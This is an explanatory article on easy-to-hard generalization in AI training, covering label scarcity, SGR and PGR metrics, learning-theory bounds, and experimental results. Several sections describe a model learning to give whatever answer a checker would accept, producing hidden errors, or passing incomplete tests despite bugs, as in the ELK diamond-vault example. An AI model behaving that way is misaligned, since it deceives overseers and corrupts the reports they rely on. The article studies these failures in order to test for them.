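# When training on easy examples may not carry over to hard ones, and how to test for it

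## What easy-to-hard generalization is and why people rely on it

Easy-to-hard generalization is when an AI model performs well on hard cases after being trained or steered only with labelled easy cases. A label records which answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. Developers rely on this generalization because people can label some cases far more reliably than others, and the cases people label least reliably are often the ones where they most want a model's help.

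### Where labels run out

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then adjust it with labels, reinforcing outputs that people rate highly and penalising those they rate poorly. If a rater accepts a wrong answer, this second stage pushes the model towards similar wrong answers.

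Skilled raters often make such mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that people who hold or are studying for a PhD err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems, even though the problems have objective answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators labelled examples from a task on which pretrained models far outperform people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions, so checking for consistency would not have revealed the errors. Larger pieces of work are even harder to judge. A reviewer could not reliably tell whether a million lines of complicated code from a very capable model do what the user wanted or are safe to run.

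Formal mathematics is an exception. A sound proof checker accepts a proof only if it is valid, however hard the theorem, so the signal does not get worse as the problems get harder. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses this as its example of a domain where the measured goal and the real goal can coincide, and notes that in many other domains the hard part is finding an equally faithful criterion.

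Researchers have two main responses when hard cases are difficult to label. One is to improve the labels through scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot check reliably unaided. Examples include splitting the work into parts that a person can check and having two AI systems argue about it in front of a judge. The other is to leave the hard cases unlabelled, train on easy ones, and rely on that training to carry over.

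### Clean labels on easy cases, or noisy labels on all of them

Easy-to-hard generalization is closely related to weak-to-strong generalization, and the similar names are easy to confuse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. They hoped the strong model would outperform its supervisor, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization.

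Their chess experiments used both set-ups on puzzles from the site Lichess, which rates each puzzle by how well human players do against it, on the same Elo scale it uses for players. For easy-to-hard generalization, the researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, always with the correct first move as the label, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. For weak-to-strong generalization, a small model predicted the first move in puzzles of every difficulty, and a much larger model then trained on those predictions, including the wrong ones.

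In the easy-to-hard set-up, every label is correct, but the training data contain no information about hard puzzles. The weak-to-strong set-up includes hard puzzles, but their labels are often wrong, and the larger model may learn to reproduce the errors. Statisticians would call the easy-to-hard case a covariate shift, because the questions change between training and use while the correct way of answering them stays the same. Burns and colleagues left open which set-up is closer to how future models will be supervised. Labelling a real dataset involves some of both problems. Human labels are accurate on easy cases and become noisier as cases get harder, so someone has to decide at what difficulty to stop collecting them.

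The gap between easy and hard data also differs greatly across studies. Hase and colleagues trained on school questions and tested on college ones, among other pairings. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), the hard problems are longer versions of the same task, such as five-step planning problems after training on three-step ones. The easy set can also come from a different task. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues steered a model with labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on judging solutions to mathematical word problems.

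### The techniques

The lightest way to steer a model is to put a handful of solved problems in the prompt before the new question, so that the model continues the pattern. This is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Hase and colleagues used eight or ten examples. The usual baseline is zero-shot prompting, which means asking the question with no examples.

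In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on labelled examples. This adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it becomes more likely to produce the labelled answers. Some versions use less compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum, that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers collect them for statements they know to be true or false and train the probe to separate the two groups, without changing the model. They can then apply the probe to statements whose truth they don't know. They often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe can have a high AUROC even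 if the cutoff for calling a statement true is in the wrong place.

A reward model is trained to score answers. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. It can then score answers that no person has looked at. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and used them to score attempts at levels 4 and 5. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a judge might cope with harder problems better than a solver trained on the same easy data. Some of their reward models judge the final answer, and others judge each step of the working.

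In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. The reward can come from a reward model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check in which a program compares the final answer with a stored key or runs the code against tests. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas described automatic checks as providing "a clean reward signal" and said that models do well where such a feedback loop exists and struggle where it does not. But there is no answer key for problems nobody has solved. A reward model trained on easy problems will still score attempts at those problems, and whether those scores are meaningful depends on how well the reward model generalizes from easy problems to hard ones.

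Two ratios describe how much of the possible gain a training method delivers. Hase and colleagues define the supervision gap recovered, or SGR, from three accuracies, all measured on hard questions:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 62% after easy training and 65% after hard training. Easy training gives 12 of the 15 points gained from hard training, so the SGR is 80%. The ratio does not show that the model still gets 38% of the hard questions wrong after easy training. Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which has the same form but starts from the accuracy of the weak supervisor. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as their baseline because it can score far above a trained weaker one. In that case,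 a ratio that starts from the weaker model's accuracy would include, as recovered performance, some of what the strong model could do without any labels.

### The hope

Ten school-level questions are unlikely to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues and Burns and colleagues both favour the explanation that the model picked up the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and that the labels teach it very little beyond using that knowledge when it answers. Researchers call this elicitation. Hase and colleagues write that easy data draws out knowledge "in a hardness-invariant way". Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor needs only to bring that out.

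Here, a model "knows" the right answer if its internal computation contains the information needed for it, so that a suitable prompt, probe or round of fine-tuning could extract it. The hope that training on easy examples will carry over to hard ones then depends on the model having this information about both kinds of cases, representing truth the same way in both, and learning from the easy labels to use that representation rather than some other.

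The first condition can fail. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task designed to violate it, in which the "better" of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The paper tested a form of unsupervised elicitation, which steers a model using only unlabelled examples. The method did no better than guessing, because the model could not have learned this private preference in pretraining. Questions that science has not answered may pose the same problem, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to such questions.

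People want easy-to-hard generalization to work partly because hard examples cost more to label and their labels contain more errors, so a method that needs only easy examples saves expert time. A larger reason is that some plans for advanced AI depend on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines the proposal that AI agents should take over research on making AI safe. Much of that research has no clear criterion of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so human approval is a poor training signal. Developers could instead use a training proxy, an easier-to-check task whose skills might carry over. For example, they could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then ask it to design new ones.

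Bowkis and colleagues also discuss a broader version of the hope, that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will eventually make models competent at uncheckable ones. They trace it to a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Its supporters can point to writing, which models do well although no program can grade it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so models have had a usable training signal for it. That seems right, so success at writing is weak evidence of how models will do on tasks that people judge unreliably.

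### The worry

A model trained on easy examples may learn a rule that gives correct answers only where people can check them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a cow detector trained on photographs of cows in fields, which may rely on the grass and then miss a cow standing on sand. Testing will not reveal this problem if the test photographs also show cows in fields.

With language models, the learned rule that causes most concern is to give the answer a person would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond by carrying out plans too complicated for its owners to follow. The owners watch through a camera. They also train a part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only scenes simple enough for a person to be sure of the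 answer. The reporter might become a "direct translator", which puts into words what the system has worked out about the vault, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person watching the footage would believe. The person is right about every training scene, so both kinds of reporter give the same answers and training doesn't favor either. Their answers differ when a plan leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal or tampers with the camera in a way no viewer would notice. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is still there. Its mistakes are hidden errors, meaning wrong answers that the person checking would accept.

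This is an argument that the failure is possible. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy scenes would be honest, since translating what the system has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer. Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect the danger to grow. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human opinion, so a rule based on it will be easy to learn. Their experiments used small models as supervisors, and a larger model has had no particular practice in predicting small models' mistakes. The results may therefore look better than they would in the real situation, where the supervisors are human. Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of OpenAI's work on the problem, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that relying on weak-to-strong generalization where nobody can check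 the result involves "a leap of faith on generalization". He disliked taking that leap and suggested using weak-to-strong generalization to validate other methods instead.

### How the idea developed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the oversight problem its standard statement, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot is meant to maximise how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody has time for such an inspection after every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. But a robot trained on visible dirt may score well by hiding the mess. The paper suggested giving the true reward a small fraction of the time and having the robot learn which of the quicker signals predict it.

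In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked whether networks trained on small instances of an algorithmic problem could solve larger ones. That same year, Christiano and colleagues treated training on easy questions as the obvious first strategy for getting honest answers to hard ones, and then looked for ways it could fail.

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues studied easy-to-hard generalization in an appendix to their weak-to-strong experiments. Earlier studies, from 2020 and 2023, had found that models did worse when they learned from easy or simple examples than from hard or complex ones. In 2024, by contrast, Hase and colleagues reported that training on easy data usually gave most of the benefit of training on hard data, and Sun and colleagues reported that reward models generalized to harder problems better than the models that write the solutions. Later work has been less encouraging.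 *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi et al., 2026) found that transfer between difficulty levels was often limited, and Canavan and colleagues found no technique that worked reliably on datasets they had built to be less convenient than the usual ones.

Someone deciding whether to rely on easy-to-hard generalization for a particular task can test it in steps. They can start by stating what makes the hard cases hard and measuring transfer on hard cases with known answers. They can then look for signals that match the truth only on the easy cases, plant false answers to see whether the method catches them, and search for the worst cases an opponent might choose. The people checking the answers also need to be tested, to find out how often they accept wrong ones, and open-ended work with no answer key needs its own test. After release, the tester can watch how the model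 behaves as users bring it harder tasks. The last step is to weigh these results together and decide how much to trust the model, and on which cases.

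## Saying in what way the hard cases are hard

Before measuring anything, a tester should write down how the target cases differ from the training cases. Cases can be harder in several ways, and a model that handles one kind of difficulty may fail on another.

### Five ways a case can be hard

Some hard cases are familiar kinds of problem that need more steps or more knowledge. In one word problem that Hase and colleagues use, John hires a driver to take him to work and back, 30 miles each way, five days a week for 50 weeks a year, at $2 a mile plus a monthly bonus of $150. Finding the yearly cost, $31,800, takes eight steps by their count. A 2023 Llama model solved it when given only two- and three-step problems as examples.

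Other cases are hard because a surface feature suggests the wrong method. Suppose that in the easy word problems "more" always signals addition, and the model then meets this question: "Ana has 12 marbles, three more than Ben. How many does Ben have?" A child can solve this in one step, but a model that learned to add whenever it sees "more" will answer 15.

Sometimes an opponent chooses the cases. In the vault that Christiano and colleagues imagine, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steals the diamond only if no viewer could notice. A random sample of ordinary days would almost never include this situation, but the robber creates it on purpose. The vault's own planning system can also produce such cases, because it searches a huge number of action sequences for ones whose predicted footage people rate highly, and people can rate faked footage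 as highly as real footage.

An answer can also be wrong in a way the checker doesn't detect. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model that rewrites code to run faster. The new version passes every supplied test and does very well on speed benchmarks, but it has a bug on an input none of the tests cover. Optimising against an incomplete set of tests is enough to cause this, even if the model didn't intend to deceive anyone.

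Finally, some cases have no settled answer. People want a self-driving car to be safe and comfortable, but nobody has written a complete formula for that, and careful passengers may disagree about how much comfort to give up for a little more safety. An unsolved scientific question has a right answer, but nobody can supply it yet. In both cases the tester lacks ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the model and of the person checking it.

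A case can be hard in more than one of these ways. The robber's trick, for example, is both an opponent's choice and an error that the checker misses. A tester should list every kind of difficulty that applies, because success on longer word problems is evidence about still longer ones but provides very little evidence about a rigged camera.

### How researchers measure difficulty

Researchers need a number for difficulty so that they can split their data into easy and hard. Hase and colleagues started from what people mean when they call a problem hard. It may be one that only specialists can solve, that takes longer, or that leaves people less certain of their solution. Experts may disagree about the answer while agreeing that one exists, or the only reliable method may be expensive, such as running an experiment. Hase and colleagues then chose seven measures they could apply to individual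 questions.

| Measure | What it records | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade level | Schooling usually needed to answer | Grades 3–5, or high school | Grade 8, or college |
| Expert rating | Score on a three-point scale | 1 | 3 |
| Cognitive skill | Five levels, from remembering to evaluating | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 |
| Reasoning steps | Facts or sub-problems to combine | 1–2 (trivia), 2–3 (word problems) | 4–5 (trivia), 6–11 (word problems) |
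| Question length | Number of words | Below the 30th percentile | Above the 70th percentile |
| Answer length | Number of characters | Below the 30th percentile | Above the 70th percentile |
| Minimum description length | How poorly small models predict the answer | Below the 30th percentile | Above the 70th percentile |

The last measure is based on how well small models answer a question. In its main version, the researchers trained several small models on between 5 and 900 examples and averaged the probability that the models gave to the correct answer. A question is hard if this average is low. The measure imitates a future in which a strong model faces questions that its weaker supervisors can't answer.

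Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure except answer length on the high school and college questions. But Hase and colleagues describe the correlations between the measures as "fairly low", so a question that is easy by grade level may still need many steps. If a model trained on questions from low grades has already seen plenty of multi-step reasoning, good results on higher grades would overstate how far the training carried over. They conclude that researchers should test with several measures.

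All seven describe how hard a question is to answer, but none records whether a person would accept a wrong answer to it. Most of them would count the marble question as easy. Minimum description length might rate it as hard if the word "more" also misleads small models, but the score would not distinguish a misleading question from an obscure one.

Models carry information about how difficult problems are. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes to predict difficulty from the activations of 60 models. They scored each probe by how closely its ranking of the problems matched the actual difficulty ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best probe reached 0.88 on competition mathematics problems and 0.81 on programming contest problems, both graded by how well people did on them. The best probe reached only 0.58 on school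 word problems, which were graded by how often language models solved them.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human-judged difficulty better than difficulty estimated from other models' results. The comparison is not clean, because the sets contain different problems, and school word problems probably span a narrower range of difficulty, which would make them harder to rank. Their second experiment gives some further support, because as reinforcement learning improved a small mathematics model, the probe for human-judged difficulty became more accurate and the probe for model-judged difficulty became less accurate. A tester with a choice should therefore prefer human ratings, since model-based scores may go out of date as models improve.

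A difficulty signal inside the model could help a tester sort unlabelled cases. But the model could also use that signal to treat hard cases differently from easy ones, so testers cannot assume that training on easy examples will also draw out the model's knowledge about hard ones.

### Hard to solve and hard to check

A problem can be very hard to solve and still easy to check. A recent example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the problem 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis held that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ steps.

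In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms, found by their AI models, that do better. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, so the hypothesis is false.

The conjecture had stood for 27 years. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company verified it the next day in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof and anyone can repeat the check.

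People still have to make sure they are checking the right thing. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the written paper. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but someone had to compare the formal statement with the hypothesis to know that. Proof checkers also test only validity, so they would not detect that an argument had been published before. Scientific American reported that another OpenAI proof, about packing balls in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions, presented an argument from a 2016 paper as new.

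In 3-SAT, a claim that a solution exists is easier to check than a claim that none does. Anyone can quickly test a solution once its values are written down, but no known form of proof that there is no solution is always short.

Developers need easy-to-hard generalization for cases that are hard to check. When checking is easy, they can train on the hard cases directly and use the checker to label them. Some cases that are hard to check are easy to answer. A model may summarise a thousand-page legal file in a minute, while a careful reader may need a week to find the summary's mistakes. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo said that AI will probably do much or most of the solving in research and leave people to verify and explain, at least "until next year".

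### Why easy cases cannot settle the matter

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 easy yes-or-no questions, and a checker labels every one correctly. The model might learn to answer truthfully, or it might learn to give the answer the checker would accept. Both rules match all 1,000 labels. A million more easy questions wouldn't show which rule the model learned, because both rules give the same answers to those too.

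Now suppose the checker is wrong on 30% of 1,000 hard questions. For simplicity, assume the model has worked out the true answer to all of them. The two rules then give different answers to 300 questions.

| Rule | Easy questions | Hard questions, scored against the truth | Hard questions, scored by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Answer what the checker would accept | 100% | 70% | 100% |

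The last column can mislead the developer. If the same checker grades the hard questions, the truthful model looks worse and the developer may discard it.

Mistakes in the easy labels also push training toward imitating the checker instead of answering truthfully. If the checker misjudges 10 of the 1,000 easy questions because of a common misconception or another consistent error, the truthful rule matches 99% of the labels, while the rule that imitates the checker matches all of them. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because a model that imitates the checker can't predict them any better than a truthful model can.

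These two rules are the direct translator and the human simulator from the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center. The report makes them precise by assuming that the AI system and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The system's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The person's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator works out the person's variable from the system's variables. The human simulator reasons within the person's network, starting only from the footage and the list of actions.

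Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of this kind only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model has the information to know this. Swapping the diamond for a fake meets this standard, but a borderline dispute about what counts as tampering does not. The argument therefore covers errors that the checker misses, but not questions with no settled answer.

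An obvious remedy is to add training cases in which the checker would be fooled but someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to trick a second person who is watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that they were used, and concludes that nothing happened. A model that imitates this observer gets some training cases wrong, so training discourages the imitation.

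A model that imitated an observer patient enough to check all 100 weaknesses would match every label, but it would still fail if the vault's planning system exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more so that the operator could set harder traps, but the same problem returns if ordinary training finds useful facts with less computation than it takes to explain them to people. Each improvement to the data rules out some bad models but leaves others that fail only in cases beyond what people understand. Experimenters can also plant a false rule to find out which rule a method picks up.

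### What might favour the truthful rule

Training may favour one of two rules that match the labels equally well, and researchers have suggested several reasons why it might favour the truthful one. Astral Codex Ten's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* instead suggests that a model in this position might as well flip a coin.

One is simplicity. A penalty on complexity should favour translation over imitation, because a model that imitates a person has to represent everything the person believes and how they draw conclusions, while a model that translates only has to represent how each human concept corresponds to something it already computes. Christiano and colleagues reply that the complexity of imitation is fixed by the human, while the complexity of translation grows as the AI system's view of the world becomes less like ours. A system that tracks solid objects can easily report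 how many people are in a room. The translation is longer if the system tracks only molecules, and longer still if it tracks only atoms or fields, so it could end up more complex than imitation.

Developers could also penalise computing time, since a translator can reuse work that the system has already done. But if the training questions need little reasoning, imitation takes little time too. The penalty can even favour imitation. In the robber's plan, the tampering comes first and the theft comes later, if at all. Once the camera is compromised, the system can already predict that no viewer will believe the diamond has gone, but it can't yet predict whether the robber will take it. A model penalised for taking longer may therefore report what the viewer will believe.

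The Alignment Research Center later invited proposals for other penalties and ran into similar trouble. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward models whose answers vary more. A bad model could pass by using the AI system's internal state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the footage.

Pretraining gives a different reason for hope. Hase and colleagues suggest that it may leave a model with a representation of truthfulness that is the same across subjects and levels of difficulty. If so, easy examples could elicit it. But a model trained to predict what people write, including their mistakes, may be just as well prepared to predict what people believe as to judge what is true.

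The outcome may then depend on how prominent each idea is in the model's activations, because training on a small set of labels tends to pick out the most prominent feature that fits them. If that feature is truth, easy examples will probably be enough. Canavan and colleagues built some of their datasets so that another property would stand out more than truth. Prominence can vary between datasets and models, so a tester has to check it in each case.

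### What learning theory can and cannot guarantee

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of learning from examples, assumes that examples are drawn at random from some source, called a distribution, and that a loss function scores how bad each answer is. The theory bounds the expected loss on new examples from the same distribution under the same loss function. If a model correctly answers 1,000 new easy cases chosen at random, a tester can be 95% confident that the model's error rate on such cases is below about 0.3%, but this calculation gives no bound for hard cases.

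Moving from easy cases to hard ones is a distribution shift, meaning that the source of the examples changes. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving extra weight to training examples that resemble the target cases, but only if such examples exist. A checker who makes mistakes on the hard cases adds a second mismatch, because the loss function then measures the checker's approval when the developer wants to measure truth.

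Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose an extension called Aligned-PAC. They replace the single training goal with a collection of requirements, which they call proxies. Each has its own loss function $\ell$, its own distribution of examples $\mathcal{D}$, and a threshold $\tau$ for an acceptable loss. The aim is to find a model $h$ that keeps this probability small:

$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\Big]$$

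This is the chance that the model violates a requirement drawn at random from the whole collection $\mathcal{T}$. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in hazardous situations. Separate thresholds prevent slightly better imitation over many ordinary miles from outweighing worse handling of a rare hazard, as could happen under a single average.

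Their results on validation show how many examples a test needs. Suppose a tester wants to catch any model that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, on a loss scale from 0 to 1. By one of their theorems, if the tester picks 120 requirements at random and checks each on 35 fresh examples, or 4,200 in total, such a model will pass all 120 checks at most 5% of the time.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove a result about training, under two strong assumptions. Some single model must satisfy essentially every requirement by a margin, and the training procedure must find a nearly optimal model for any weighting of the requirements. Training then runs in rounds, each giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models handled badly. This produces a set of models that meets every training requirement on average when one is picked at random for each use. The result covers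 only the training requirements, and they leave open how many of these a model must satisfy before success carries over to new ones.

The guarantees also depend on which requirements are in the collection. A long list of near-duplicates may leave out something important. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, but warn that the agent may share blind spots with the model it is testing.

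The difficulty in testing easy-to-hard generalization is measuring the loss. If the score comes from the checker's judgement, a model that answers what the checker would accept can pass all 120 checks as easily as a truthful one. To tell the two models apart, the tester needs hard cases scored some other way, and the easiest to get are those with known answers.

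## Measuring transfer on hard cases whose answers are known

A developer who has correct answers to both easy and hard questions can simulate the real problem by training a model on only the easy ones and grading it on the hard ones. The developer first sorts the questions by difficulty and drops the middle ones, so that the easy and hard sets are clearly separated. One copy of the model then trains on easy questions. For comparison, a second copy trains on the same number of hard questions, and a third gets no training. All three copies then answer hard questions that were in neither training set.

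The untrained copy shows what the model can already do, and the hard-trained copy shows what hard labels would add if the developer could get them. Without the hard-trained copy, a tester who sees no improvement from easy training cannot tell whether it failed to carry over or whether this amount of training is too little to help on hard questions, even with hard labels.

Hard questions are scarce, which limits the size of both training sets. One of the datasets Hase and colleagues used had only 603 college-level questions, so they trained every probe and fine-tuned model on 160 examples to leave enough for the test. They also ran each experiment five times with different random examples, because a model's score depends partly on which examples it gets.

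### Two ratios and when to ignore them

SGR divides the gain from easy training by the gain from hard training, both counted from the untrained copy's score on the hard questions. PGR is the matching ratio for weak-to-strong experiments. Let $W$ be the accuracy of the weak supervisor, $S$ the accuracy of a strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and $C$ the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels. Then

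$$ \text{PGR} = \frac{S-W}{C-W}$$

Burns and colleagues measured PGR in an experiment on photographs. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled 56.6% of them correctly. A stronger model reached 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's answers and 74.9% after learning from the correct ones. Training on AlexNet's answers therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the stronger model trained on correct answers, a PGR of about 42%. An easy-to-hard experiment has no weak supervisor, so SGR is the natural choice there.

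A good result for the three copies might be 50% untrained, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, which gives an SGR of 8/10, or 80%.

If the three accuracies are 50%, 49% and 51%, the formula gives −1/1, or −100%. But on a 500-question test each percentage point is only five questions, so ten more correct answers from the easy-trained copy would have raised its SGR to +100%. Luck alone can produce differences of that size, since a model that would get half of all such questions right will usually score between 46% and 54% on 500 of them. The ratio is meaningless here because hard training produced no measurable gain for easy training to recover.

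The ratio can also look perfect when training lowers accuracy. If the untrained copy scores 50% and both trained copies score 45%, the SGR is −5/−5, or 100%. A tester should therefore always report the three accuracies, and include the ratio only if the hard-trained copy clearly beats the untrained one.

### Where easy labels did nearly as well

The experiments by Hase and colleagues are the main evidence that easy training can be enough. They used four sets of questions:

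- ARC, multiple-choice science questions from American schools, grades 3 to 8
- a part of MMLU with high school and college questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science
- StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts
- GSM8k, school word problems

They mainly tested Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, using a few examples in the prompt, probes and fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% for each of the six human measures of difficulty they tested. On MMLU, the SGR stayed near 100% for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

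The individual estimates are much less certain than that range suggests. For ARC, which has 1,588 hard test questions, the SGR by grade level was 96%, give or take 10 points. For college questions in MMLU it was 97%, give or take 59 points. For StrategyQA it was 72%, give or take 93 points, so easy training could be anywhere from slightly harmful to much better than hard training. The evidence for good transfer is that the results mostly point the same way.

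On word problems that take six or more steps, Llama-2 got about 24% right after easy examples and 28% after hard ones. The SGR was 79%, but the model still failed about three problems in four.

A low untrained baseline also raises the SGR, because training on easy examples and training on hard ones both produce the large initial gain. Across word problems of all difficulties, Llama-2 got 4.8% right with no examples in the prompt and 56% with eight worked solutions. If a better prompt had raised the untrained model's accuracy on the hard problems to 20%, and the trained accuracies had stayed the same, the SGR would have fallen from 79% to about 45%. Testers should give the untrained copy the best prompt they can find.

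Hase and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that the examples teach only the format, by putting trivially simple questions in the prompt in the same format as the test. Accuracy on hard questions changed with the difficulty of the examples, which would not happen if the examples taught only the format. The researchers ran this check on MMLU and StrategyQA but not on the word problems, where the baseline was lowest.

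They also asked when a developer should prefer easy labels even if hard ones are available. They first assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so the same budget buys twice as many easy labels. Probes trained on the easy labels then did better on hard questions more often than not. They also assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones and tried different error rates on MMLU. Easy labels gave better results once 10% of them, and therefore 20% of the hard ones, were wrong. Both assumptions are plausible for specialised subjects, but they do not hold where a program can mark hard answers cheaply, as in much of mathematics and coding.

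### Training a judge on easy problems

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model that judges solutions carries over to hard problems better than one that writes them. They trained reward models on competition mathematics problems at levels 1 to 3, then had a model write many solutions to each problem, up to 1,024 in the largest runs. Weighting each solution's vote by the reward model's score worked better than choosing the most common answer. The gain was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, although the reward model had never trained on a hard problem.

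They then used the reward model to train the solver with reinforcement learning. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with human supervision on easy problems only, reached 34.0% on the full test. The best earlier system of this kind, which had trained on all levels, reached 33.0%. Reinforcement learning helped mostly on easy problems, where it raised accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of roughly three problems, since about 260 of the 500 test problems were hard. With a different set of training solutions, the gain on hard problems was larger, from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven problems.

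The effect was clearer in programming. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory coding exercises and had it pick the best of 16 programs. With this selection, a 34-billion-parameter solver passed every test on 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 3.3% for a single attempt. On 100 competition problems, it solved three, up from none.

They did not report SGR or PGR, because easy-trained models sometimes beat models trained on all levels. In one comparison, the easy-trained solver got 14.9% of the hard problems and the solver trained on every level got 13.7%, which leaves no gap to recover. They evaluated the reward model mainly by how much it improved the solver's answers, not by its accuracy on individual steps. An improvement in the chosen answers is good evidence that the scores carry some information about hard problems, but it doesn't show how often the reward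 model gives a high score to a wrong solution.

### Widening the gap

The step from high school to college is modest. When Hase and colleagues replaced the high school examples with easier ones, transfer to college questions got worse. The SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science questions in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones. Surprisingly, third-grade questions still gave over half the gain that college questions did. The error bars on college questions are wide, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but later work has also found that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows.

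Results were worse in chess. The models that Burns and colleagues tested had seen many chess games in pretraining, so they were already strong without further training. The researchers trained them on 50,000 easy puzzles at each rating cutoff except the lowest, where only 25,000 were available. This training improved average accuracy across all the test puzzles, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more, accuracy was equal to or slightly below that of the model without this training. The benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the training cutoff, but became a loss on the hardest ones.

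An average over all test questions would have hidden this. The chess models' overall improvement came mostly from puzzles like the ones they had trained on. The mathematics results of Sun and colleagues have a milder version of the same pattern. A tester who wants to know about hard cases needs a separate score for them.

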